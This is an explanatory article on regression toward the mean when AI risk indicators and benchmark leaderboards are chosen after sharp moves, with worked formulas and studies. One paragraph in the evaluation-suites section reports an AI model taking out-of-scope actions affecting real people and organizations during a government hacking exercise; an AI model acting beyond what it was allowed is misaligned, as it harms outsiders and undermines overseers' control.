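# Choosing AI risk indicators after a sharp move: regression toward the mean and how to guard against it

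## What happens when an indicator is chosen because it just moved

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of something picked for an extreme reading to give a less extreme one next time, because part of the first reading was chance. An indicator is a number that people follow over time as a sign of AI risk or progress, such as a benchmark score or a monthly count of incidents. Regression toward the mean matters here because people often start following an indicator just after a jump draws their attention to it.

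Suppose a committee reviews forty measures of AI risk every quarter. Each measure has a usual level of 100, nothing real changes all year, and the readings vary only by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measure that rises most in a quarter will climb about 30 points on average, from roughly 85 to roughly 115. Suppose this measure is the number of reported frauds with cloned voices, and the committee puts it on the watch list and sends a stern letter to the companies that sell voice-cloning tools. The next quarter's reading will be 100 on average, and it will be lower than the previous one almost nine times out of ten, whether or not the committee sends the letter.

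The committee picked the measure with the largest rise, which had read low by chance in one quarter and high by chance in the next. Those chance effects don't carry over to later quarters, so the number fell without anything pushing it down.

### What a reading contains

Most AI indicators come from benchmarks, evaluation suites, incident databases or dashboards. Benchmarks are standardized sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats them as the main indicators now suitable for risk models. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that a developer or an outside tester runs on each new model. An incident database collects reports of things that went wrong. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm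 or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". A dashboard shows several indicators side by side and updates them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* is a dashboard, and most of the insights listed beside its risk-classification timeline concern categories that have risen.

Any reading combines the real level of the thing being measured with noise and the effects of how people measure and report it. Noise is the part that would not recur if someone measured the same thing again, such as the effect of which questions happened to be on the test, or which of several similar frauds a journalist happened to write up. Changes in measurement, however, can last. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) cites the suicide statistics of Prussia, which rose 20 percent between 1882 and 1883, when record keeping passed from the local police to the national civil service. A jump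 like that has no reason to reverse the following year, since the new clerks keep counting in the new way. A burst of press attention may raise a count for months and then fade.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count combines people's readiness to report, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven. If twice as many people use a voice tool and the risk per user stays the same, the count doubles. More people are harmed, but the tool has not become more dangerous for each user. Regression toward the mean concerns only the noise around the real level, so a committee that has allowed for it still has to check whether reporting or exposure has changed.

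### Galton's heights

The idea began in the study of heredity. Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale. Children deviated from the general level of 68¼ inches, on average, by two-thirds as much as their parents did, so parents who averaged three inches above that level had children about two inches above it.

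Galton attributed regression toward the mean to dilution. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are on average ordinary, and that their contribution weakens the parents'. But when he read the same table in the other direction, he found that the parents of an exceptionally tall man deviated from the mean, on average, only a third as much as the man did. Dilution cannot explain this, because parents do not inherit height from their children.

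Regression toward the mean happens because most cases start near the middle. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) illustrates this with Galton's device, in which small balls fall through rows of pins. Balls that end up far to the left started, on average, nearer the middle, because many more balls start in the middle and drift left than start at the far left and drift right. The same applies to a dashboard if most of its indicators sit near an ordinary level. An extreme reading is then more likely to come from an ordinary indicator that chance pushed toward the extreme than from an even more extreme one that chance pushed back toward the middle.

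Campbell and Ross note that regression in a time series is toward the general trend line, which may itself be climbing. Many AI trends climb steeply, so a benchmark score can set another record next quarter and still have regressed, if it is less far above its trend than before.

*Scientific Misunderstanding*, a 2026 reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, objects that "because of regression" explains nothing by itself, and that the expected movement depends on the comparison group. The same schoolboy should be expected to gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all pupils or only with boys. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice. Reports of voice fraud might be expected to fall back toward their own past average, toward the average for all AI fraud, or toward a rising trend in the use of voice tools. Statistics alone cannot settle which, because the answer depends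 on facts about fraud. The warning to the committee still holds in a narrower form. To the extent that noise helped produce the peak, the peak overstates how far the indicator has really moved from whatever level the committee had good reason to expect beforehand.

### Declines, targets and ceilings

A fall after a peak is sometimes a real decline. Regression takes a reading back toward its expected level, so a number that drops well below that level and stays there needs another explanation. The indicators that nobody chose can also help distinguish a real decline from regression. In the invented case, the measure that fell the most last quarter will tend to rise by about 15 points next quarter, even though the committee ignored it, and the average of all forty will barely move. If the top riser falls and the biggest faller climbs by a similar amount, chance is enough to explain both.

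Goodhart's law resembles this error more closely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In that everyday sense, the damage comes from how people respond to the measure. If developers train a model on a benchmark's own questions, its score rises but its general ability may not. In the committee's case, nobody was targeting the count of voice frauds when the error occurred, and the count is as good a measure after the committee adopts it as it was before. Scores on a benchmark that people are gaming also tend to keep improving while the underlying ability lags, whereas regression moves a number back toward its usual level even though what it measures has not changed.

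There is a real overlap, though. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that go under the one name. In three of them something about the system changes or differs:

- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into an unusual region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention breaks the relation, as when a teacher alters grades and they stop being a sign of learning.
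- **Adversarial:** other people with goals of their own exploit the measure.

The remaining mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, needs none of this. They model the measure as the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects cases with a high measure is partly selecting for high noise, and should expect the goal to be lower than the measure suggests. The committee made this same error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

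Benchmark scores that have jumped for several model generations may stop jumping because there is little left to gain, and this can be confused with regression toward the mean. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. A ceiling flattens a series even when measurement is precise, whereas regression requires noise and can occur anywhere on the scale.

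Regression toward the mean can be hard to distinguish from the effects of a bounded scale. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) followed individual test questions from one version of a language model to another, and found that accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had been low and mostly fell where it had been high. Noise would produce that pattern, and so would the limits of the scale, since accuracy on a question that a model always answers correctly can only fall. The pattern did not account for every change, however. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse, and a purely statistical pull toward the middle would not affect different subjects in different model families. Ceilings also make selection for luck worse, because noise determines more of the ranking once the leading models have nearly equal scores.

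### Alarm at the peak, reassurance at the fall

Choosing an indicator at its peak leads to two opposite mistakes. The first is alarm, in which the committee takes a reading of 115 for the new level of voice fraud and acts on it, when the real level is still 100.

False reassurance comes a quarter later, and it can do more harm because it also happens when the risk really has grown. Suppose the real level of voice fraud has risen from 100 to 110 and chance lifts the reading to 130. The next reading is 110. The committee sees a drop of 20 points and stops investigating, even though fraud is 10% higher than before. The reading of 110 is accurate, but the committee should have compared it with 100 instead of 130.

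If the committee credits its letter with the drop, it commits the regression fallacy, which is to credit an action for a fall that would have followed an extreme reading anyway. Campbell and Ross analyzed the classic case. Connecticut had 324 road deaths in 1955, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that everyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for thirty days on a first offense. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff declared that the program had saved forty lives. Campbell and Ross plotted road deaths from 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise just before it, and only trivially larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958.

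The psychologist Donald Campbell returned to the case a year later in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969). He judged it highly probable that the 1955 peak had prompted the crackdown, and that at least part of the later drop would have happened without it. He called such effects "probably the most recurrent form of self-deception" in the literature on social reform. Deaths did not rise in any of the following years on the chart, which was unusual for such a volatile series. Campbell thought the policy had done some good, but the figures could not support the claim that it had saved forty lives.

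Medicine has the same problem. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression is easily mistaken for a program's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, adds that regression becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only a sub-sample selected by its first reading. The second condition applies to a watch list of indicators chosen because they recently rose.

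### How much of this anyone has measured

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) catalogs several well-studied parts of this argument, including the tendency for the best of several noisy estimates to disappoint once chosen, and for small units to be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Of the fifty top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the smallest 3 percent, about four times their share. This can happen even if small schools are no better than large ones, because their averages vary more. A dashboard that ranks incident categories by percentage change will favor rare categories for the same reason.

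Work on AI indicators is recent and covers parts of the problem. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the winner's curse on leaderboards, where the top score tends to overstate the scorer's true level because the scorer was chosen for that score. They describe the effect as "largely unexamined in LLM evaluation". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that incident counts alone are a poor measure of risk.

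Nobody seems to have measured the whole effect directly, by taking a set of AI risk indicators adopted after a jump and checking how far later readings fell back. Such a study would need the date each indicator was added to a dashboard, the reason for adding it, and readings for both the chosen indicators and those passed over. Until someone does this, the case for a bias in AI risk tracking rests on arithmetic and on evidence from other fields. That is enough to expect the bias wherever people pick noisy indicators for their latest movement, but not to estimate its size.

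## How to calculate how far a chosen indicator will fall back

A committee can estimate in advance how far a chosen indicator will fall back. It needs to know how widely the readings vary and how much of that variation is noise. The calculation depends on whether the committee selects every indicator above a cutoff, selects the largest change out of many, or reacts to a jump in a single series.

### Every indicator above a cutoff

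Suppose the committee follows several hundred indicators, all rescaled to average 100, and puts the highest 5 percent on its watch list. Medical researchers face the same situation when they enroll patients because of an extreme first measurement. For such studies, Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, gives the average fall at the second measurement:

expected fall = σ(1 − ρ)λ(z)

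- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the readings across all the indicators, roughly how far a typical reading lies from the average.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the first and second readings. At 0 the first reading is useless for predicting the second, and at 1 it predicts the second perfectly. If the real levels stay the same between the two readings, ρ equals the reliability.
- z is the height of the cutoff above the average, in standard deviations.
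- λ(z) (lambda) is how far above the average the selected readings lie on average, also in standard deviations. It equals φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of readings above the cutoff.

Suppose an indicator's readings average 100, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6 between one reading and the next. The top 5 percent begins 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at about 116.5. The standard normal curve has a height of 0.103 there, and dividing that by 0.05 gives a λ of 2.06. Indicators chosen from the top 5 percent therefore average about 120.6 at first. They are expected to fall by 10 × 0.4 × 2.06, or about 8.3 points, to about 112 at the next reading.

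The formula works because, when readings are normally distributed, the best forecast for any indicator puts it at a fraction ρ of its current distance from the average. A stricter cutoff therefore produces a bigger fall in points, although the fraction lost stays at 40 percent. With the same σ and ρ, Linden gets a fall of 6.1 points for a cutoff one standard deviation above the average, 7.8 points for a cutoff at 1.5 standard deviations, and 10.7 points for the top 1 percent.

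A fall of this size can account for almost all of an apparent improvement. In one of Linden's examples, researchers enroll people who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average and expect their scores to drop by 8 points after treatment. Regression alone would produce 7.755 of those points, leaving 0.245 for the treatment. The study would need 8,661 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, but a calculation that ignored regression would give nine. A committee trying to show that its letters to companies had worked would have almost no chance of detecting such an effect with forty indicators.

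### The largest change out of forty

Suppose a committee compares forty indicators with their levels last quarter and picks the one that rose most. Suppose also that the real changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in measuring them is independent and has a standard deviation of 2. Because the noise is independent of the real changes, their variances add, so the observed changes have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The reliability is the share of this variance that comes from real changes, which is 1/5, or 0.2.

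The next step is to find how large the top change will be. For n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the largest is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others fall below x, and the factor n is needed because any of the draws could be the largest. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a version for any rank. The integral has no simple solution, but Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, lists its values for samples of up to 200. Each value is then multiplied by the standard deviation that applies. For forty draws the value is 2.16. The popular shortcut √(2 ln n) gives 2.72, about a quarter too high.

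Multiplying 2.16 by 2.24 gives an expected top change of about 4.8. A fifth of that, about 1.0, is real, and the other 3.9 is noise.

Suppose the two spreads were swapped, so that real changes have a standard deviation of 2 and noise has a standard deviation of 1. The observed changes would vary as much as before, and the largest change would still average 4.8, but about 3.9 of it would now be real. Because both cases look the same on a dashboard, the committee needs another round of readings or a separate measure of the noise, such as results from running the same test twice, to tell them apart.

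This overstatement can occur even when everyone measures well. Senn (2008), in a comment on exaggerated research findings, points out that an unbiased method gives the right answer on average for a given true effect. It doesn't follow that the true effects behind a given observed result average out to that result. Senn compares this mistake to concluding that all Europeans are Greeks because all Greeks are Europeans.

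The table shows what happens when the number of candidates or the amount of noise changes. Real changes have a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of noise | Reliability | Largest observed change | Real part of that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.2 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
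| 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.06 | 8.9 | 0.5 |

The bias grows slowly as candidates are added. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found that (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ closely matches the expected maximum for two to a hundred million candidates. By that formula, the largest of a million draws is only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Most of the bias comes from the first few dozen candidates, so a committee that trims its list from 200 indicators to 40 will still have most of it.

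Noise matters much more. When its standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4, the largest change a committee sees nearly doubles, but the real part of that change halves.

Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, define this bias as the expected gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the item that produced it. They observe that the gap narrows as the true values spread further apart, as it did when the two spreads were swapped.

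### A jump in a flat series

An indicator will sometimes jump even when its real level stays fixed, and about half of such a jump should reverse at the next reading. This follows if each reading is the fixed level plus independent noise (e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on), where each noise term has variance s².

The latest change is e₂ − e₁ and the next is e₃ − e₂. They share e₂ with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s². Each change has variance 2s², so their correlation is −s²/(2s²) = −1/2.

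Since both changes have the same spread, the next change is expected to be half the size of the latest one, in the opposite direction. This is why, in the invented example, the committee's count of voice-cloning frauds fell back only to 100 after jumping from about 85 to 115. The other half of the jump came from the low starting point.

Many real series combine noise with changes that last. In these series, the correlation between one change and the next lies between −1/2 and 0. Doubling it and dropping the minus sign gives the share of the variance in changes that is temporary. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, applied this to elementary schools in North Carolina. Changes in fourth-grade math scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the next year's changes, so 74 percent of the variance was temporary. A school whose math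 score rose by 10 points more than usual should therefore expect to lose about 3.7 of them the following year. When the measure was how much the same pupils had improved since third grade, the correlation was −0.45 and the temporary share was 90 percent.

Kane and Staiger found that the same schools' scores were far more reliable than the changes in them, with only about 13 percent of the variation in scores being temporary. Schools differ greatly in ways that persist from year to year, and subtracting last year's score removes most of those differences while adding that score's noise. An indicator can therefore be a good guide to which risks are large but a poor guide to which are growing, so a committee that chooses indicators by their latest change is using the less reliable measure.

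In 1999 Provincetown had the greatest improvement of any school system in Massachusetts. The *Boston Globe* ran a long story on how Provincetown had changed its teaching. Only 22 students had taken the test, but readers had to find that number in the detailed table of results.

Small schools were more likely to rank at the top in North Carolina, as in Pennsylvania, because their averages were noisier. The state honored the 25 schools with the largest gains each year, and over four years 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools made that list at least once, compared with 1.2 percent of the largest tenth. A committee with forty indicators, some noisier than others, should therefore estimate the fall using the noise of the indicator it picked, which is probably higher than the average for all forty.

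The half-reversal also applies to the best-of-forty example. The top change of 4.8 included 3.9 points of noise, about half from a low first reading and half from a high second one. Only the noise in the second reading will disappear next quarter, so the next reading should fall by about 1.9. If the committee had measured the change from a well-established average over many quarters, nearly all the noise would be in the latest reading, and the expected fall would be close to 3.9.

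### Dawid's selection problem

The best-of-forty calculation multiplies the largest change by the reliability and makes no further adjustment for the committee having picked the largest. This may seem too lenient, since the largest of 200 changes had more opportunities to be inflated by chance than the largest of ten.

The statistician Philip Dawid examined this question in 1994, using an agricultural trial in which researchers test several crop varieties and then estimate the true yield of the best performer. Classical statistics requires a correction for having picked the best performer. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. If the analysis uses all the data, its answer is the same whether the researchers chose the variety in advance or because it came first.

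Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested this by simulation. True values had a variance of 1 and noise had a variance of 4, as in the best-of-forty example, so the simple rule estimates the true value as 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 times the observed value. Senn simulated groups of ten candidates 1,000 times, picking one candidate at random in half of the runs and the highest in the other half. The true value rose by 0.19 for each point of observed value among the random picks and by 0.20 among the highest picks.

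Under these conditions, a reading of 4.8 has an expected real part of about 1.0, whether it was the highest of 10 candidates or of 200. Adding candidates makes very high readings more common, but it doesn't change how much to discount a given reading.

Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that assuming a known spread of true values is like having already seen thousands of them, each measured almost perfectly, so the results of nine rivals add nothing useful. He contrasts this with a researcher who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them into ten groups of twenty and reports the average of the best group. The other nine groups contain direct evidence about the same true value, so even a Bayesian has to take the selection into account. The same would apply to someone who ran one model ten times on a benchmark and published the best run.

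The true values of AI indicators are usually partly related, because their real changes share causes. If more people start using voice and image tools, for example, several kinds of fraud may grow together. Senn models this by giving each true value a group component and an individual one. The other readings then help estimate the group component. In one of his examples, the noise variance is half the variance of the true values, the top reading is 3 and the others average 1. The simple rule estimates the top indicator's true value at 2. With a hundred indicators whose true values were all identical, the estimate would drop to about 1.0. When most of the variation is individual, the estimate can be slightly above 2.

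Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, derived an exact formula for such cases, which also lets the noise have a common part. They found that the simple rule can err in either direction:

- If real changes have more in common than the noise does, the rule overstates the winner. Fraud reports fit this case if wider use drives all the categories up while the errors in each count are unrelated.
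- If the noise has more in common than the real changes do, the rule understates the winner. An automated grader that is too generous to every model on one day helps them all equally, so it can't explain why one of them came first.

The error can be large. Lu and Deng took ten candidates with noise variance 4, where half of the variation in true values was common to the group and the noise was independent. Suppose the highest reading is 3.25, a typical result. The simple rule gives 3.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, but the exact answer is 0.40. Senn had approximated the relation in this setup by fitting a straight line to simulated winners, which gives 0.368, or 8 percent too low. The line is less accurate for unusual readings. It is off by almost 25 percent when the highest reading is only 1.5, which happens about one time in ten.

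Dawid warned in a comment on Senn's 2013 post that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data. A committee choosing among related indicators should therefore treat the real part of 1.0 in the best-of-forty example as a rough estimate, which is probably too high if the indicators tend to rise together.

### What the formulas assume

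All these calculations assume that the average stays the same. If every indicator in the cutoff example rises by 10 points between readings, the chosen ones will gain about 1.7 points instead of losing 8.3. Noise can also hide a real trend. In North Carolina, the share of pupils in grades three to five who were proficient in math rose from 55 to 70 percent between 1994 and 1999, but Kane and Staiger found that only 11 percent of schools improved in all five years.

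The cutoff formula also assumes that readings vary as much the second time as the first. When they don't, Linden replaces σ(1 − ρ) with σ₁ − ρσ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the first and second readings. With a cutoff 1.5 standard deviations above the average, σ₁ = 10 and ρ = 0.6, the expected fall is 7.8 points if σ₂ is also 10, but 1.9 points if σ₂ is 15. If σ₂ is 20 and ρ is 0.9, the chosen group should rise by 15.5 points. Linden advises checking whether such values are plausible before trusting the result. They might be plausible for AI indicators if the fastest-growing ones are pulling away from the rest.

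The noise must also be independent from one reading to the next. Suppose half of each quarter's chance deviation carries over into the next quarter, perhaps because one widely read story keeps prompting similar reports. The correlation between successive changes then falls from −1/2 to −1/4, so only a quarter of a jump reverses at the next reading, and more of it fades over later ones. A committee that checked once and saw a small decline might wrongly conclude that most of the rise was real.

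The formulas assume a roughly normal distribution, but incident counts are often skewed, with low counts in many months and very high counts in a few. Linden notes that the standard equations substantially underestimated regression in an earlier example with skewed data.

The simple rule can also correct too much. Simon and Simon simulated 1,000 quantities, of which 990 had a true value of 0 and ten had a true value of 6, all measured with a noise standard deviation of 1. The reliability across the whole set is about 0.26, so the simple rule would estimate the true value behind a reading of 6 at about 1.6. But noise would almost never lift a true 0 that high, so the reading almost certainly comes from one of the ten. If most AI risks are steady and a few are growing very fast, the simple rule will greatly underestimate the fast-growing ones, which matter most.

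Even when the assumptions hold, the committee has to estimate ρ from past data. It should use all the indicators it considered, including those it did not choose. Linden treats ρ as known and suggests trying a range of values. In the cutoff example, the expected fall is 12.4 points if ρ is 0.4 and 4.1 points if ρ is 0.8.

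## Evaluation suites: top scores and sudden jumps

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of tasks, and a different set of similar tasks would give a slightly different average. When a model either passes or fails each task, the typical size of this chance variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the model's score as a fraction and N is the number of tasks. A model that solves 79 percent of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A model that fails 10 percent of 30 safety scenarios has a standard error of about 5.5 points, more than half the failure rate itself. Three failures in 30 scenarios are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. Even zero failures would not rule out a true rate of 10 percent, because a model with that rate would pass all 30 scenarios about 4 percent of the time.

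Some serious cases involve samples this small. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 11 percent or as high as 35. This range covers only repeats of the same test, and a different exercise might produce a higher or lower rate.

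The noise in a monthly count changes every month, but a benchmark usually keeps the same tasks, so the score of a model that happens to suit those 500 tasks will barely move on a retest. The overstatement will show only when someone tests the model on new tasks. A committee therefore can't wait for a lucky top score to fall by itself, and has to use the results it already has to estimate how much of the score is luck.

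### Measuring the winner's curse on leaderboards

Xu and colleagues do this by resampling, which means drawing many artificial test sets from the real one and watching what selection does to the scores. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, allowing the same row to come up more than once.
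3. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and take the winner's score.
4. Subtract that same model's score on the full benchmark. The difference is usually positive, because winning a draw takes some luck.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, since a full set of 500 tasks is less noisy than a set of 268.

The result is an estimate of how far the top score overstates the winner's true level. The same procedure gives corrections for the lower places. Each correction applies to a leaderboard position, not to a particular model.

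Drawing whole rows matters because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If a draw happens to contain many easy tasks, all the scores rise together and no model gains an advantage. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters because a small lead on the real leaderboard may be due to luck, and full-sized draws reproduce every such lead as if it were a true difference in ability. Smaller draws are noisier, so luck has more influence on which of two close models scores higher, as it did in the original evaluation. But draws that are too small also hide real differences.

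In a simulation, two models that truly solve 50 and 50.5 percent of tasks each take a test of 500 tasks. The winner scores 51.5 percent on average, although its true level averages only 50.3 percent, and the worse model wins 43 percent of the time. The correction reduces the overstatement from about 1.2 points to 0.2. When the better model truly leads by ten points, it almost always wins and its score needs no correction, but the method still subtracts about 0.2 points and so slightly understates its level.

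Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks covering software engineering, customer service by AI agents, instruction following and the quality of written answers. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The table gives half of the 14 corrections, and its last column counts the models that the method could not confidently separate from the leader.

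| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
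| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but corrections also differ between benchmarks of the same size. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom each have 114 tasks and seven models, yet the correction is 2.2 points for Retail and 0.2 for Telecom. Telecom's is smaller because its leader is clearly ahead of its rivals and because luck has little effect on a score as high as 98 percent.

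Adding tasks reduces the overstatement slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. By that rule, the instruction-following test would need roughly 750 tasks instead of 50 to bring its correction down to one point.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from 12 public code repositories. When Xu and colleagues took their snapshot in early 2026, two systems shared first place at 79.2 percent, a score overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the resamples, and the third-placed system in 26.4 percent. The record on this benchmark had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

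That comparison is rough because the 0.9-point figure describes the leaders in the snapshot, while each new record in 2025 had to beat an earlier record that was itself probably too high. Thirteen rises in a row can't all be luck, but someone who saw only one of the smaller rises had little reason to conclude that the new leader was better than the old one.

The overstatement of 0.9 points is much smaller than the nearly five points, or 2.7 standard errors, that the best-of-n formula would give for 173 equally good competitors with independent luck. It is smaller because most of the 173 are too weak to win by luck, and because an easy or hard set of tasks moves the strong ones' scores together. The simple formula is therefore a poor guide for a leaderboard on which everyone takes the same test.

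#### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models and computed the correction using only the first half, then scored the models on the second. They did this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks. The top-ranked model's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after.

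The first number is larger than most of the corrections in the table because scores on half a benchmark are noisier than scores on a whole one. By the same calculation, selecting on the full benchmarks would inflate the top score by about 1.7 points. The check is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the theory behind the method. It only tests whether luck on one set of tasks carries over to another, and the luck mostly did not carry over.

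A second check used 100 simulated benchmarks modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true abilities were known. The correction cut the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but it cut the typical error for an individual winner only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Any one corrected score can therefore still be much too high or too low.

The method assumes that the list of models is fixed and that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population of similar tasks. Tasks from the same code repository may not be independent, since a model that knows one repository well will do well on all its tasks. When Xu and colleagues allowed for this on SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 1.16 points, close to the 1.12 from ordinary resampling in the same test. The correction could change more on other benchmarks, such as Tau2 Telecom.

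Resampling misses several sources of error. It takes each model's recorded answers as given, so it ignores the variation from rerunning the model or the automated judge. It also can't detect that a model saw the questions in training, or that a developer tried twenty versions of a system and submitted the best. Either would make the top score more misleading than the correction implies. Resampling also doesn't account for changes in how testers ask the questions, which can move safety scores in particular.

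### Choosing the benchmark that moved most

Leaderboards select the highest-scoring model on one benchmark. A committee that watches an evaluation suite often adds a second selection by asking which benchmark has moved most since the last model. Even if nobody picked the model for its score, this second selection tends to favor benchmarks on which chance raised the new model's score and lowered the old one's.

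Suppose a suite has 20 benchmarks of 100 tasks each, and models score around 75 percent. A new model's true gains average three points, with a standard deviation of two points between benchmarks. Each benchmark score has a standard error of 4.3 points. If the old and new models' results on the same task correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores on each benchmark also has a standard error of about 4.3 points.

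Observed gains will then have a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and the largest of 20 will average nearly 12 points. The reliability of the differences between benchmarks is only 0.18, so the real gain on that benchmark is about 4.6 points. If the committee makes this benchmark its main indicator, it will report a gain more than twice as large as the real one.

Suppose the next model is again three points better in true ability. About half of the luck in the earlier jump came from tasks that happened to suit the middle model, and that luck won't carry over to the next model. Its score on the chosen benchmark should therefore be about half a point lower than its predecessor's. The committee will see a jump followed by a stall, even though the models improved steadily, and may conclude that a dangerous ability has stopped growing.

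Small benchmarks, like small schools, are more likely to show the largest changes by chance. Safety tests are often small because realistic scenarios take a lot of work to write.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some sudden jumps mislead because of how the test awards marks, not because of luck. A dispute over this began in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models did no better than guessing until, at some size, accuracy rose sharply. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. This pattern alarmed people worried about risk, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

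Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric often creates sudden jumps in scores. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time will get the whole number right 11 percent of the time. That rises to 35 percent when per-digit accuracy is 90 percent, and to 60 percent when it is 95 percent. A 15-point improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore raises the reported score by almost 50 points.

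Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on the GPT-3 family of models. When they replaced all-or-nothing marking of arithmetic with a count of wrong characters, the sudden rise became steady. Using more test questions also helped, because small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to get a few answers right. Across BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

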